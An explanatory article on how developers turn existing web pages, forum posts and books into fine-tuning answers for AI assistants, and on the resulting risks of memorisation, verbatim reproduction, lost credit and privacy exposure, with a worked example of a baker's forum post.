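# Copying, credit and privacy when AI assistants are trained to answer with existing human writing

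## How assistants learn to answer, and what counts as copying

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained to answer requests, partly by showing them example answers. Developers can pay people to write these examples, generate them with another model, or take them from existing web pages, books and forum posts. Existing writing is plentiful, but its authors did not write it for an assistant, and most of them will never learn that it was used to train one. An assistant trained on such writing might repeat its sources word for word, use an author's work without credit, or disclose personal information about people mentioned in the documents. The likelihood of these problems depends on how the training works.

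### From text predictor to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it is good at predicting each next token in a huge body of text. The resulting "base model" can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that is given "What is the capital of France?" and continues by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. After further training, the model replies that the capital is Paris.

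The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, produces most of that change. Developers assemble pairs of an instruction and the answer the model should give, called the response target. A chat template then turns each pair into a single run of text, with special marker tokens that show whether a turn belongs to the system (standing instructions from the developer), the user or the assistant. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a model of that name, describes introducing the template at this stage. In use, the software adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model, which is still a text predictor, predicts the tokens that follow until it produces the marker that closes the turn.

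The next stages are preference training and reinforcement learning. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and developers train the model to give answers more like the preferred ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the model's answer is correct, for instance in mathematics. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, lists the stages in this order, and Lambert says leading developers run many rounds of them.

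When an assistant is trained to answer, existing writing enters most directly through supervised fine-tuning. Lambert explains that fine-tuning gives the model one specific response to learn, while preference training works on whole responses and teaches the model what a better one looks like. In reinforcement learning, the model trains mostly on text it has generated itself. Direct preference optimisation is a partial exception. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as fine-tuning directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, so a developer could use a human passage as the chosen answer.

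### What the fine-tuning loss rewards

Training lowers a number called the loss. For an instruction *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, the fine-tuning loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer's next token, given the instruction and the answer's earlier tokens. Pretraining applies the same formula to all the text. In fine-tuning, developers usually leave the instruction's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce answers rather than questions. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) computed the loss only on the assistant's parts of a conversation, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same method.

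Suppose the target response begins "Rinse the rice", and the model gives "Rinse" a probability of 0.2 and "Wash" 0.6. The first term of the loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.6. The probability on "Wash" does not lower the loss, even though "Wash" would have served the cook equally well. Training raises the probability of "Rinse", and at 0.9 the term falls to about 0.1. The loss does not depend on who wrote the answer, whether they agreed to its use, or whether a paraphrase would work as well.

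The probability that the model, sampling freely, will reproduce an entire answer word for word is the product of the answer's token probabilities. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities, so the loss on the answer is exactly the negative logarithm of the chance of verbatim reproduction. Lowering the loss therefore raises that chance.

A fine-tuned model does not necessarily recite the answers it was trained on. Reproducing a long passage verbatim requires very high probabilities throughout. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a 50-token passage whose tokens each have a probability of 90% comes out whole only about once in 200 attempts. Fine-tuning also changes the model's parameters in small steps. For the model OLMo 2, the peak learning rate,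 which governs the size of each step, was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning, according to Lambert. Repetition, however, makes memorisation more likely. EngGPT2's developers passed over their fine-tuning data five times, and *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) describes duplicated text as a well-established driver of memorisation. The formula shows that fine-tuning pushes a model towards its training answers, but only measurement can show how closely the model reproduces a particular text.

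### Three places an answer can come from

A developer could build a training pair around the instruction "Why does bread go stale?" in several ways. The developer could hire someone to write a few sentences about starch, which would be a purpose-written answer, or save a stronger model's reply to the question, which would be a model-generated answer. The developer could also start with a paragraph on stale bread that a baker posted years ago, keep it as the answer and have a model write the question. The baker's paragraph is found text because it existed before the training pair and the baker didn't write it as an answer for an assistant.

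The mix of human-written and model-generated examples used for fine-tuning has changed over the years. According to Lambert, OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, from 2022, on about 10,000 examples, mainly written by humans. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, used about a million examples, mainly generated by models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) made more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers from documents of the kind used in pretraining. They required at least 80% of each answer to consist of excerpts from the source document. To save computing time, their model writes only the opening and closing words of a passage, with a marker for the gap, and ordinary software copies in the rest from the source. They used the pairs to pretrain models from scratch, so their work shows how developers can obtain such answers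 at scale but gives less evidence about what the answers do in a later fine-tuning stage.

The three origins overlap. Patel and colleagues let the model rephrase an excerpt slightly or put a few words in front of it. Generated answers can also contain existing writing. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that on average 8–15% of the text from the assistants tested lay in strings of at least 50 characters that also appear verbatim online. A developer who trains on another model's replies presumably picks up some of that text, with no record of where it came from.

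### Memorised text and printed text

People use "memorised" both for something inside a model and for something in its output. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) separates the two. A model has memorised a piece of training data if an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece can be reconstructed from the model by any means. Memorisation is a capacity the model acquires in training and has whether or not anyone uses it. Regurgitation is when such a copy appears in the model's output, whatever the user wanted. Extraction is when someone deliberately gets the copy out, using prompts or further training chosen for that purpose.

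A sentence from *The Great Gatsby* shows how a model can memorise text without always reproducing it. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 1 30B, a base model, the first part of the sentence that begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy", and calculated a 35.2% probability that it would supply the remaining 32 tokens exactly. That is very high for a run of that length and hard to explain unless the model had memorised the line. The line is famous, so the training data may have included it on many web pages as well as in the novel. Yet roughly two attempts in three produce something else, and only one of the three sampled continuations in the paper is exact. If a filter blocked long matches with published books, or users asked only about tax returns, the sentence would never appear, but the model would still have memorised it.

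Some memorised passages are very unlikely to be printed even when someone tries to extract them. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) concluded that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was text that the model would almost certainly print verbatim within 100,000 attempts. Their tests on books count some probabilities as low as 10⁻²¹ as evidence of memorisation. At that probability, someone sending a thousand queries a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to extract the passage. Such a low probability can still be evidence because the researchers also scored a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training data ended, and nothing in that book's own prose scored as high.

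That comparison is needed because language is predictable. When the same team had OLMo 2 32B complete Wikipedia passages, the model reproduced the next ten tokens about a quarter as often for entries it could not have seen as for entries it had trained on. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before calling it extraction. Cooper (2026) defends this convention in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. A match also does not prove memorization if the prompt already contains the text, since a capable assistant will repeat whatever a user asks it to repeat.

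Aerni and colleagues added the term "non-adversarial reproduction" for verbatim overlap with existing text in answers to everyday requests, such as for a tutorial or a letter, when the user isn't trying to elicit it. This is the case that matters most to ordinary users. They reserve "regurgitation" for text that someone has extracted deliberately. Cooper and Grimmelmann's wider sense is more useful for judging assistants because it also covers copying that nobody asked for. Overlap is weaker evidence than extraction, though, because the 50-character strings that Aerni and colleagues count are far shorter than 50 tokens and include stock phrases as well as rare sentences.

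### Three harms that come apart

An assistant that quotes the *Gatsby* sentence and names Fitzgerald as its author has repeated his wording, but it has credited him and revealed nothing about a private person.

An assistant can fail to credit a writer without repeating any of the writer's wording. For example, a critic might propose an unusual reading of a novel on a little-read blog, and an assistant might later give a student the same reading in different words without naming the critic. A search for matching text would find nothing, but the critic would still lose credit for the idea. The student may also be harmed by handing in the idea as original. Aerni and colleagues raise the same concern about copied fragments, which users may pass on believing the text is new.

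An assistant can reveal personal information without copying any wording. For example, someone might describe a neighbour's illness in a forum post and mention the street, and the assistant, when asked about the neighbour, might report the illness in its own words. The harm falls on the neighbour rather than the author of the post. Credit would make it worse, because a link to the post would lead readers to the street. Measures of copied text are also poorly suited to this harm, because a telephone number is much shorter than 50 characters and would never count as overlap on its own.

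Even for creative work, an owner might object to more than near-exact copying. Cooper and Grimmelmann discuss pictures that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 produced of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford. Anyone would recognise him, but no training image showed that scene, so the pictures are not memorisation in the technical sense.

The harms can occur separately, so a remedy for one can leave another unchanged or make it worse. For example, paraphrasing every found answer before training would reduce verbatim copying, but it would also remove the traces that might let authors recognise their own work.

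### Compared with what, and copying of which text?

An experiment cannot yet answer the question "Does training on found text make an assistant copy?" because the question doesn't specify a comparison. Found text is at a disadvantage against purpose-written answers, because copies of it may be scattered across the web and it was quite possibly in the model's pretraining data. The contrast with generated answers is less clear, since they also contain some existing writing. A comparison with no fine-tuning would instead test the effect of fine-tuning itself.

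The question also leaves open which text the assistant copies. It might recite the new answers in the fine-tuning set, or older text from pretraining, which fine-tuning can make it reproduce even when the fine-tuning data does not contain that text. Cooper insists on this distinction and cites experiments in which Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and then obtained pieces of *New York Times* articles that the model had learned earlier.

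Borkar and colleagues isolated the memorisation caused by fine-tuning. They fine-tuned base models on a million short sequences at a time, then excluded from their results every sequence that the base model could already complete. In one model, the rate of memorisation ranged from 0.015% of sequences for web text to 4.6% for company email. The datasets differ in subject, format and repetition as well as in who wrote them, so we cannot tell from these rates how much the origin of an answer affects memorisation.

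A direct test would train three copies of one base model on the same list of instructions, one with purpose-written answers, one with generated answers and one with found answers, all matched for length and repetition. It would then check whether each copy recites its own new answers, excluding anything the base model could already recite, and whether it recites older text that appears in none of the three sets. If training on found text makes the model recite the new answers, developers can screen those answers or drop them. If it makes the model recite older text, removing a particular author's page from the fine-tuning set will not protect that author, because the model learned the page in pretraining.

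## Turning existing documents into training answers

Most documents do not come with a question, so a developer who wants to use one as a training answer has to supply the question. In instruction backtranslation, a model reads the document and writes an instruction that the document would answer. The name comes from machine translation, where developers often have good sentences in the target language but no source-language versions, so they have a model translate the sentences back into the source language. In both cases, the text that the model learns to produce was written by a person, and only the input was generated by a model.

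### From a web page to a training pair

Li, Yu and colleagues named the method in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023). They started with LLaMA, a family of base models from Meta, and two collections of text. One was 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers from the Open Assistant project, and the other was English web pages from ClueWeb, a research collection. They cut the pages into segments, each a heading and the text beneath it. They kept segments of 600 to 3,000 characters and dropped those with repetitive sentences or with words such as "advertisement" or "forum" in the heading. This left about 502,000 segments.

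The team then fine-tuned LLaMA on the Open Assistant pairs to predict the instruction from the answer. This "backward" model generated an instruction for every segment. For a passage describing the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts, it generated "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era."

Many of the half a million pairs were poor, either because the web text was bad or because the instruction did not fit it. The team fine-tuned another copy of LLaMA on the Open Assistant pairs, this time to write answers from instructions, and had it score each candidate from 1 to 5. They trained a better model on the best pairs, used it to score all the candidates again, and kept the 41,821 that scored 5, about one in twelve. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on more unselected pairs did not improve its answers, but fine-tuning it on more top-scoring pairs did.

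The scoring prompt also affects whose writing is kept. Text that looks like a forum answer or draws on a blogger's personal experience gets the lowest mark, and helpful text that reads like an excerpt from a web page gets a middling one. Full marks go to text that could pass for the work of an AI assistant. The filter therefore favors human writing that shows few signs of its author. It is also imprecise. One of the researchers rated 250 pairs by hand and judged only 52% of the ones the improved model picked to be good.

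A segment that passes keeps its exact wording. In training, each web pair includes the same instruction, "Answer with knowledge from web search", and each Open Assistant pair includes a different one. These instructions indicate which style the model should use but do not identify the page or its author.

### Stories, emails and whole chapters

Köksal, Schick and colleagues (2023) published a similar procedure, called "reverse instructions", in *LongForm* four months before Li and colleagues. To get models to write longer texts, they used GPT-3 to write instructions for 10,000 documents from C4, a cleaned-up web crawl, and for the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia articles. To avoid junk, they took only C4 pages whose links had at least three upvotes on Reddit, then sorted these into 10,000 groups by content and took one from each.

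In one example, a writer admits loving pizza rolls dipped in ranch dressing and expects to die before 30 because of it. GPT-3 supplied the matching instruction, "Describe your favorite snack food." A model trained on this pair learns to report a stranger's tastes in the first person.

Some documents already have a question. Köksal and colleagues also took 4,380 answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and used the original questions as the instructions. They added 372 emails from the energy company Enron, with instructions built from the subject lines. This trains the model to produce real correspondence, and one of the models that Borkar and colleagues tested memorised company email more often than any other text they tried.

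In *Suri*, Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024) applied backtranslation to about 20,000 texts of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 words each. The texts came in equal shares from fan fiction, web pages and Books3, a collection of some 197,000 books from the file-sharing site Bibliotik. For each text, GPT-4 wrote a main goal and about ten constraints on content or style. Three hired readers checked 30 of the texts against their constraints and found that the texts fully met about 87% of them.

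The software that prepared the books stripped out tables of contents and acknowledgments as irrelevant, which removed some of the credit the books contained. Pham and colleagues did keep a record of the sources. Because of copyright concerns, they published only the titles and identifiers of the Books3 texts, with a program that lets anyone who already has the collection rebuild the pairs.

### How much of the wording survives

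Later methods supply the question and also change the answer. Of these, Patel and colleagues' method stays closest to the original wording, requiring at least 80% of each answer to come from the document. They start with real questions instead of documents, and gathered about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, search engines and forums. A small model then replaced the specific details with labelled blanks, so that a question about one illness became "what effects does [a medical or psychological condition] have?" This produced about 18 million templates, each with a short description of the sort of document that could answer it.

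To match templates with documents, an embedding model turns each template's description and each document into a list of numbers, so that texts on related subjects get similar lists. A single list would blur the contents of a long page, so every document gets six, one for the whole text and five that give most weight to successive parts of it. The software finds templates whose descriptions have lists close enough to one of the document's lists, and samples six of those templates. In the finished data, the position emphasized by the matching list had a correlation of 0.99 with the position of the excerpt, so the questions cover different parts of a page.

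Another small model fills in the blanks and assembles the answer, using tags to mark the excerpts that software then copies from the source. A judge model then scores each pair from 1 to 5 for how well the answer addresses the question, and the software keeps those that score at least 4. On the larger of two document collections, the model trained on judged pairs won 61.4% of comparisons with the model trained on unjudged pairs, but on the smaller one it won only 46.5%.

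The judge's scale covers relevance and clarity but doesn't penalize answers for sounding like a forum, so material that Li and colleagues' prompt would mark down can pass. One published example starts from a mailing list for people with insulin pumps. A member describes the effects of diabetes on the gums and teeth, and another replies that she knows all this and still won't floss five times a day. The training answer to "what effects does diabetes have?" repeats the first member's sentence, including its missing space before "this results in increased incidence of caries and loss of teeth". It leaves out the members' names and their argument, turning an informal remark from one person to another into a general medical answer.

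Patel and colleagues did not test whether their models memorise or recite these excerpts, and Li and colleagues ran no such test. Patel and colleagues present near-exact excerpting as a safeguard, because a model that copies a passage has less chance to invent facts. Excerpting also leaves long runs of an author's wording in the training answers.

Back-and-forth translation keeps less of the original wording. In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) generated and scored instructions much as Li and colleagues had, then had Llama-2-70B-chat, an existing assistant, improve the answer in each pair. They told the model to keep the text "as similar as possible, copying text where possible", and to try not to add facts. They also told it to leave out extraneous information and make the answer read as if an AI assistant had written it. These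 demands conflict, and the amount of original wording that survives varies from pair to pair.

The model sometimes added facts despite being asked not to. One source document was a single sentence announcing that Apple had completed its purchase of the music app Shazam. The rewritten answer runs to several paragraphs and includes quotations from both companies' chief executives that do not appear in the source. Rewriting can also lose the person who was speaking, even when it keeps a name that the source cites. An answer based on an article about light rail in San Jose still credits Mike Rosenberg of the *Mercury News* for his figures, but it turns someone's memory of seeing the slow trains downtown in 1990 into a plain statement that the trains are slow.

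Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, relied less on the page's text. For a third of their 100,000 pairs, a model read the page, wrote a question for it, and drafted an answer without using the page. They then gave the model the page again to improve the draft. They prompted it for an answer that is "of high quality and factually correct" and did not ask it to keep any of the page's wording, so the final answer took mainly information from the page.

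In the other two thirds, the instruction contains the page and a request to rework it, and the model's new version becomes the answer. Since the fine-tuning loss usually leaves out the instruction, the model being fine-tuned reads the author's text without learning to produce it, except where the new version repeats it. Before either procedure, the model that writes the new versions also writes a profile of the page's author in no more than 30 words, and the instruction must suit that profile. The profile is used to imitate a plausible user, not to credit the author. Jiang and colleagues did not test for memorisation.

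### What developers gain from found text

Using existing text is cheaper than hiring people to write answers, and it does not require a stronger model to imitate. Li and colleagues tested whether it is also good enough using AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model. Their version of the largest original LLaMA model won 83.7% of the comparisons, while Guanaco, a model of the same size fine-tuned on 9,000 Open Assistant examples, won 71.8%. The large improvement came from combining web answers with Open Assistant answers, and the web answers alone were no better than the Open Assistant answers.

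Existing documents also offer more variety. Nguyen and colleagues counted the distinct three-word sequences in several sets of answers. Raw web text had the most, rewritten web text had slightly fewer, and answers that models had generated from scratch had far fewer. They also used a tagging model to count the topics and intentions in each answer. Raw web answers averaged 8.3 tags and rewritten ones 6.6, compared with 4.4 to 5.2 in four well-known sets of model-generated answers. Those four sets answer different questions, which may account for part of the gap.

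Rewriting the text improved answer quality. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-70B on 51,200 pairs and evaluated it with AlpacaEval. The model won 87.4% of comparisons when trained on raw web answers that had passed the filter, and 91.7% when trained on rewritten versions. Rewriting also removed about a fifth of the tags.

They also checked whether the rewriting model was just supplying its own knowledge. Using the same 25,600 instructions, they compared training on the rewritten answers with training on answers that Llama-2-70B-chat had produced without seeing the web text. The rewritten answers gave a win rate of 90.2%, against 87.6% for the others, so the web text evidently contributed something.

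Jiang and colleagues found a much larger gap between raw and reconstructed text. With the same web pages and generating model, their reconstruction method averaged 28.2 across four benchmarks, while their version of backtranslation, which uses the raw text as answers, averaged 13.7. Magpie, a method in which a model invents both questions and answers without any web page, also scored higher than backtranslation, at 24.2.

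Another of their experiments suggests that a page may be more useful as a source of questions than of answers. They skipped the step in which the model uses the page to improve its draft, so those answers came from the model alone. The average score on instruction following fell only from 28.4 to 27.9, and the score on one of the three benchmarks improved. However, the step affects only a third of the pairs, which limits how much the average could change. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote these drafts, is also more capable than Nguyen and colleagues' Llama-2-70B-chat, so it may need less help from the page.

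Most of these benchmarks use a model as the judge, and both the scoring and rewriting prompts specify an assistant's style. Some of the measured advantage of rewriting may therefore come from style. By contrast, a small model that Patel and colleagues trained from scratch on mostly excerpted answers scored 33.0% on a test of knowledge and reasoning, while one trained on rephrased web documents scored 22.8%. But the rephrased documents were not in question-and-answer form, so the result is weak evidence about whether keeping an author's wording helps.

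Human writing has its clearest advantage in length. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model whose answers averaged about 1,100 tokens, and afterwards it wrote about 5,000 without becoming badly repetitive. The training may also have made it worse at following instructions. *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of the resulting models scored 29.0% on FollowBench, which checks whether answers obey several constraints at once, while the standard Mistral assistant scored 45.4%. The standard assistant was a later version than the one Pham and colleagues had started from, so not all of the difference is due to their training.

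### One baker's answer

Suppose someone asks on a cooking forum why their sourdough goes stale so quickly, and a retired baker replies:

> Keep it out of the fridge. Staling isn't the loaf drying out, it's the starch going back to crystals, and that happens fastest just above freezing. I ran a bakery in Leeds for eleven years, and whatever we hadn't sold by four o'clock went in the freezer. Slice the loaf first, so that you can take out two pieces at a time, and toast them straight from the freezer. A loaf that has already gone hard isn't lost either. Wet the crust under the tap, give it ten minutes in a hot oven and eat it the same day, because it will be hard again by evening. There are photos of both methods on my blog (link). Ines Calder

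A notice at the foot of the page lets anyone reuse posts under a Creative Commons licence if they credit the author. The baker and her post are invented, and the answers below illustrate what each method would plausibly produce.

| Method | Training answer |
|---|---|
| Backtranslation, or the forum's own question | The whole post, word for word |
| Excerpting | The starch is responsible. Staling isn't the loaf drying out, it's the starch going back to crystals, and that happens fastest just above freezing. |
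| Rewriting | To stop sourdough going stale, keep it out of the fridge, because staling happens fastest just above freezing. Slice the loaf, freeze it and toast the slices as you need them. To revive a hard loaf, wet the crust under the tap and give it ten minutes in a hot oven. |
| Drafting, then refining | Sourdough goes stale as its starch recrystallises, which refrigeration speeds up. Store it cut side down for a day or two, and freeze slices to keep them longer. You can refresh a hard loaf by dampening it and reheating it briefly. |

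The licence is lost first because it is in the page footer, which the software leaves out when it extracts the post. On many forums, the author's name appears only in a box beside the post, so it is lost at the same step, even though the full text of the answer is kept.

Here Calder signed the text itself, so her name and link survive if the developer uses the whole post. But the credit would be odd, because the model would learn to end its own advice on bread with a stranger's signature and to claim it had worked in a Leeds bakery for eleven years. Li and colleagues' scoring prompt would probably reject the post for those reasons. To make the post usable, a developer would be tempted to delete the personal parts, including the credit.

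The excerpted answer has 24 words, 20 of them Calder's, which exceeds the 80% requirement. The answer omits her name because it isn't part of the passage that answers the question. Other templates might match the advice on reviving a hard loaf, so one post can supply several training answers, none of which mentions her.

The rewritten answer keeps some of her phrases, such as "keep it out of the fridge" and "wet the crust under the tap". The model removes her signature and any mention of the bakery and the blog because it was prompted to leave out extraneous information. The refined draft keeps almost none of her phrasing, but its advice on freezing and reviving the loaf could have come from her post. The model added the tip about storing the loaf cut side down, and nobody reading the finished answer could tell which advice came from her post and which from the model.

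Pham and colleagues' method would skip a post this short. If Calder had written a book, the method would delete the page where she thanks the people who taught her to bake, and could then use up to 5,024 words of the rest as a single answer.

### Choosing what to keep and what to record

Keeping the original wording makes most sense when the wording itself matters, as in fiction or a long report that a model could not yet write well by itself. It also carries the most direct risk for the developer that the model will recite someone's work. For factual questions, the case for keeping a whole post is weak, because assistants trained on reworked web answers did better than those trained on raw ones in both direct comparisons.

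Light editing, such as cutting an excerpt and adding a few words in front, preserves the author's facts and leaves a passage that software can trace. Rewriting removes many exact matches, though its effect on what a model later recites is a separate question. The rewriting model may also invent material, as in the quotations from Apple and Shazam, so a developer needs to check the new answer against the original. Using the page only to suggest a question, then generating a fresh answer, takes the least from the author. With a capable model the loss in quality may be small, though some existing writing can still appear in the answer, as in any generated text.

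Whichever course the developer takes, the source record is easiest to make when the software first reads the page. It should include the page's address, the date of the copy, the author's name as given on the page, and the licence notice in force on that date. These details should be kept in a field separate from the training pair so that the model isn't trained to produce them. For an excerpt, the record should also give the start and end positions in the document, which the copying software already has to find. For a rewritten or refined answer, it should include the original passage and name the model and prompt used to change it, because it may no longer be possible to trace the source from the new wording.

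Such a record, unlike a tag that reads only "web search", lets a developer find and remove every pair made from Calder's post if she asks, test the model on the exact words used to train it, and work out what credit the licence requires.

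## Finding out which training documents a model will memorise

A developer who has kept the exact wording of every training answer can test whether the finished model reproduces any of it, but knowing beforehand which documents the model will memorise would be more useful. Borkar and colleagues showed that developers can largely predict this for plain text, and in the process measured how much memorisation fine-tuning causes.

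### How much a model memorises in one pass

The team took a million sequences of 128 tokens from each of six collections and fine-tuned base models on one collection at a time, for one pass through the data. To test a sequence, they gave the model its first 50 tokens and had it generate the next 50 by always choosing the most probable token. Only an exact match counted, and the team excluded sequences the base model could already complete from the results.

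The table gives the results for Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, with the rates converted to counts per million. The last column gives the share of memorised sequences in a fresh sample that a developer would find by inspecting the 1% of sequences that the team's classifier rated riskiest.

| Text | Memorised sequences per million | Share found in the riskiest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages (FineWeb) | 150 | 94.6% |
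| Books (PG-19) | 530 | 97.9% |
| Mathematics pages (OpenWebMath) | 3,100 | 73.5% |
| Computer code (The Stack) | 25,600 | 32.8% |
| Conversations with ChatGPT (WildChat) | 40,900 | 7.2% |
| Company email (Enron) | 45,900 | Not tested |

The model memorised email about 300 times as often as web pages. Repetition probably explains much of the gap, since emails share headers, disclaimers and forwarded text. The most memorised type of text also varies by model. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B both memorised more of the ChatGPT conversations than of the email.

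For someone training on ordinary web pages, 150 in a million is a low rate. Li and colleagues kept 41,821 web answers. At this rate, a model would memorise about six of them, if each answer counted as one sequence. This estimate assumes a small model that sees each answer once.

Larger models memorise more. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and found that the memorisation rate *m* grew with the number of parameters *N* roughly as

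$$m \propto N^{b}$$

The exponent *b* was 0.39 for the ChatGPT conversations, 0.43 for code and 0.83 for web pages. A model ten times larger would therefore memorise about 2.5 times as many of the conversations, 2.7 times as much code and 6.8 times as many web pages. These estimates are rough because they come from only five model sizes. For code, the 95% confidence interval on the exponent means that a tenfold larger model could memorise between 1.4 and 5.2 times as much. The trend may also change above 14 billion parameters.

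### Predicting memorisation from the base model

The classifier uses six properties of each sequence, all of which a developer can compute before fine-tuning. One is how much an ordinary compression program shrinks the text, which indicates how repetitive it is. Two measure how well the base model predicts the text: its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) and how much the loss varies between tokens.

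The other three describe how easily the model learns the text. The team computed the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters to fit the sequence better, and recorded its size. They then took one small training step on that sequence alone, recorded the absolute and relative drop in loss, and undid the step before moving to the next sequence.

To train the classifier, the researchers fine-tuned a model once and recorded which sequences it memorised. Given one memorised sequence and one that was not, the classifier for Pythia rated the memorised one as riskier about 90% of the time for the ChatGPT conversations and 99.9% of the time for books. Compressibility alone predicted memorisation poorly, and did little better than chance for web pages and books.

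Inspecting the riskiest 1% of a million sequences means reading 10,000 of them. For web pages, this catches nearly all the memorised sequences, but fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged is memorised. For the ChatGPT conversations, 28% of the flagged sequences are memorised, but the inspection misses most of the memorised ones. Even a perfect classifier could have caught only about a quarter of them, because the model memorised around 4% of the data and only 1% is inspected.

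Deleting the flagged sequences also reduces memorisation. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, removing the riskiest 1% of web pages and retraining left no memorised sequences. Removing the riskiest 10% cut the memorisation rate from 3.72% to 1.87% for code and from 4.87% to 2.90% for the conversations, while removing a random 10% made little difference. Accuracy on five general tests changed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

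A developer can reuse a classifier trained on one collection to predict what a model will memorise from another. Classifiers worked nearly as well on other collections as on their own, except for the ChatGPT conversations, which were harder to predict. A trial run on a small model also helps, because the 14-billion-parameter model memorised 93–95% of the sequences that the smallest model did. It also memorised many others, which the trial run would miss.

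Borkar and colleagues also looked at why a model memorises some sequences and not others. Pythia's pretraining data is public, so they could count how often short runs of tokens from each sequence appeared in it. The sequences that the base model already predicted very well overlapped far more with the pretraining data than the rest did. Among sequences that the model learned equally easily, the memorised ones usually contained text that was repeated more often in the fine-tuning data. In one large group of mathematics pages, runs of eight tokens from a memorised sequence typically appeared 4,700 times elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, compared with 35 times for similar sequences that the model didn't memorise.

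Found text can be at risk on both counts, especially if careless crawling leaves several copies of a page in the fine-tuning set. The rates do not cover books from the pretraining data that a model can reproduce after fine-tuning. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) studies this effect.

### From plain text to questions and answers

Borkar and colleagues trained on plain runs of text and list the lack of instruction tuning as a limitation. An assistant usually learns to produce only the answer, given the instruction. Its users also type questions rather than the first 50 tokens of a forum post. A model might therefore complete a passage when given its opening words but never produce it in reply to a question.

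In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples, with and without the instruction that told the model what to do. The models memorised more when the instruction was present, especially if the researchers chose when to stop training by how well the model predicted unseen text.

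However, this is weak evidence about answers. The test used passages of 32 to 40 tokens from the training examples. In several datasets the answer is only a label such as "yes" or "no", so most of each passage must have come from the input. The instructions also repeat wording across many examples, which could raise the score by itself.

A team at OpenAI ran a more informative experiment, reported in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned models on query-answer pairs in chat format and computed the loss only on the answer. Among about 10,000 banking queries, they planted invented customer records. The answer in each record contained a four-digit code. In some runs the query also contained the code, and in others it had "[redacted]" instead.

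After training, they hid the code and checked how highly the model ranked it among the 10,000 possible codes. When the query had included the code during training, the typical code ranked below 4,000th even after 64 appearances, because the model had learned to copy the code from the query without associating it with the customer. When the query had not included the code, the typical code ranked first after 16 appearances.

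The result suggests that the risk of memorisation depends on how documents are made into pairs. In instruction backtranslation, the question "Why does my sourdough go stale so quickly?" contains no hint that the baker worked in Leeds for eleven years, so the model can predict those words well only by learning them. In two thirds of Jiang and colleagues' pairs, the instruction contains the whole page and a request for a new version, so the model can take the details from the instruction. Backtranslation should therefore cause more memorisation of the source. But this conclusion extends a finding about short codes to whole passages of prose, which a model can partly predict even if it has never seen them.

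### Repetition, timing and the rest of the dataset

Each extra pass over the fine-tuning data repeats every document in it. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this repetition using documents about invented events, which could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They mixed the documents into ordinary web text at a rate of 5% and tested whether the model could supply the last 50 tokens of each one. It almost never could before training, or for similar documents that the researchers held back. Exact recall of the training documents rose with more passes.

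Slack and Al Moubayed trained models for up to eight passes over the data. Memorisation rose steeply in the first few passes, often before the model had reached its best performance on the task. On average, Pythia 2.8B memorised 12.2% of the examples and Llama 3 70B memorised 25.7%. These rates are much higher than those of Borkar and colleagues, partly because the test required only 20 matching tokens and the models saw the small dataset many times.

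They also found a warning sign that developers can use during training to decide when to stop. After each pass, they counted how many runs of four to six tokens in the true continuation also appeared, in any order, in the model's version. Examples that the model memorised in the next pass usually scored well above those it never memorised. Unlike Borkar and colleagues' classifier, this check works only once training has begun, but it doesn't need an earlier run to learn from.

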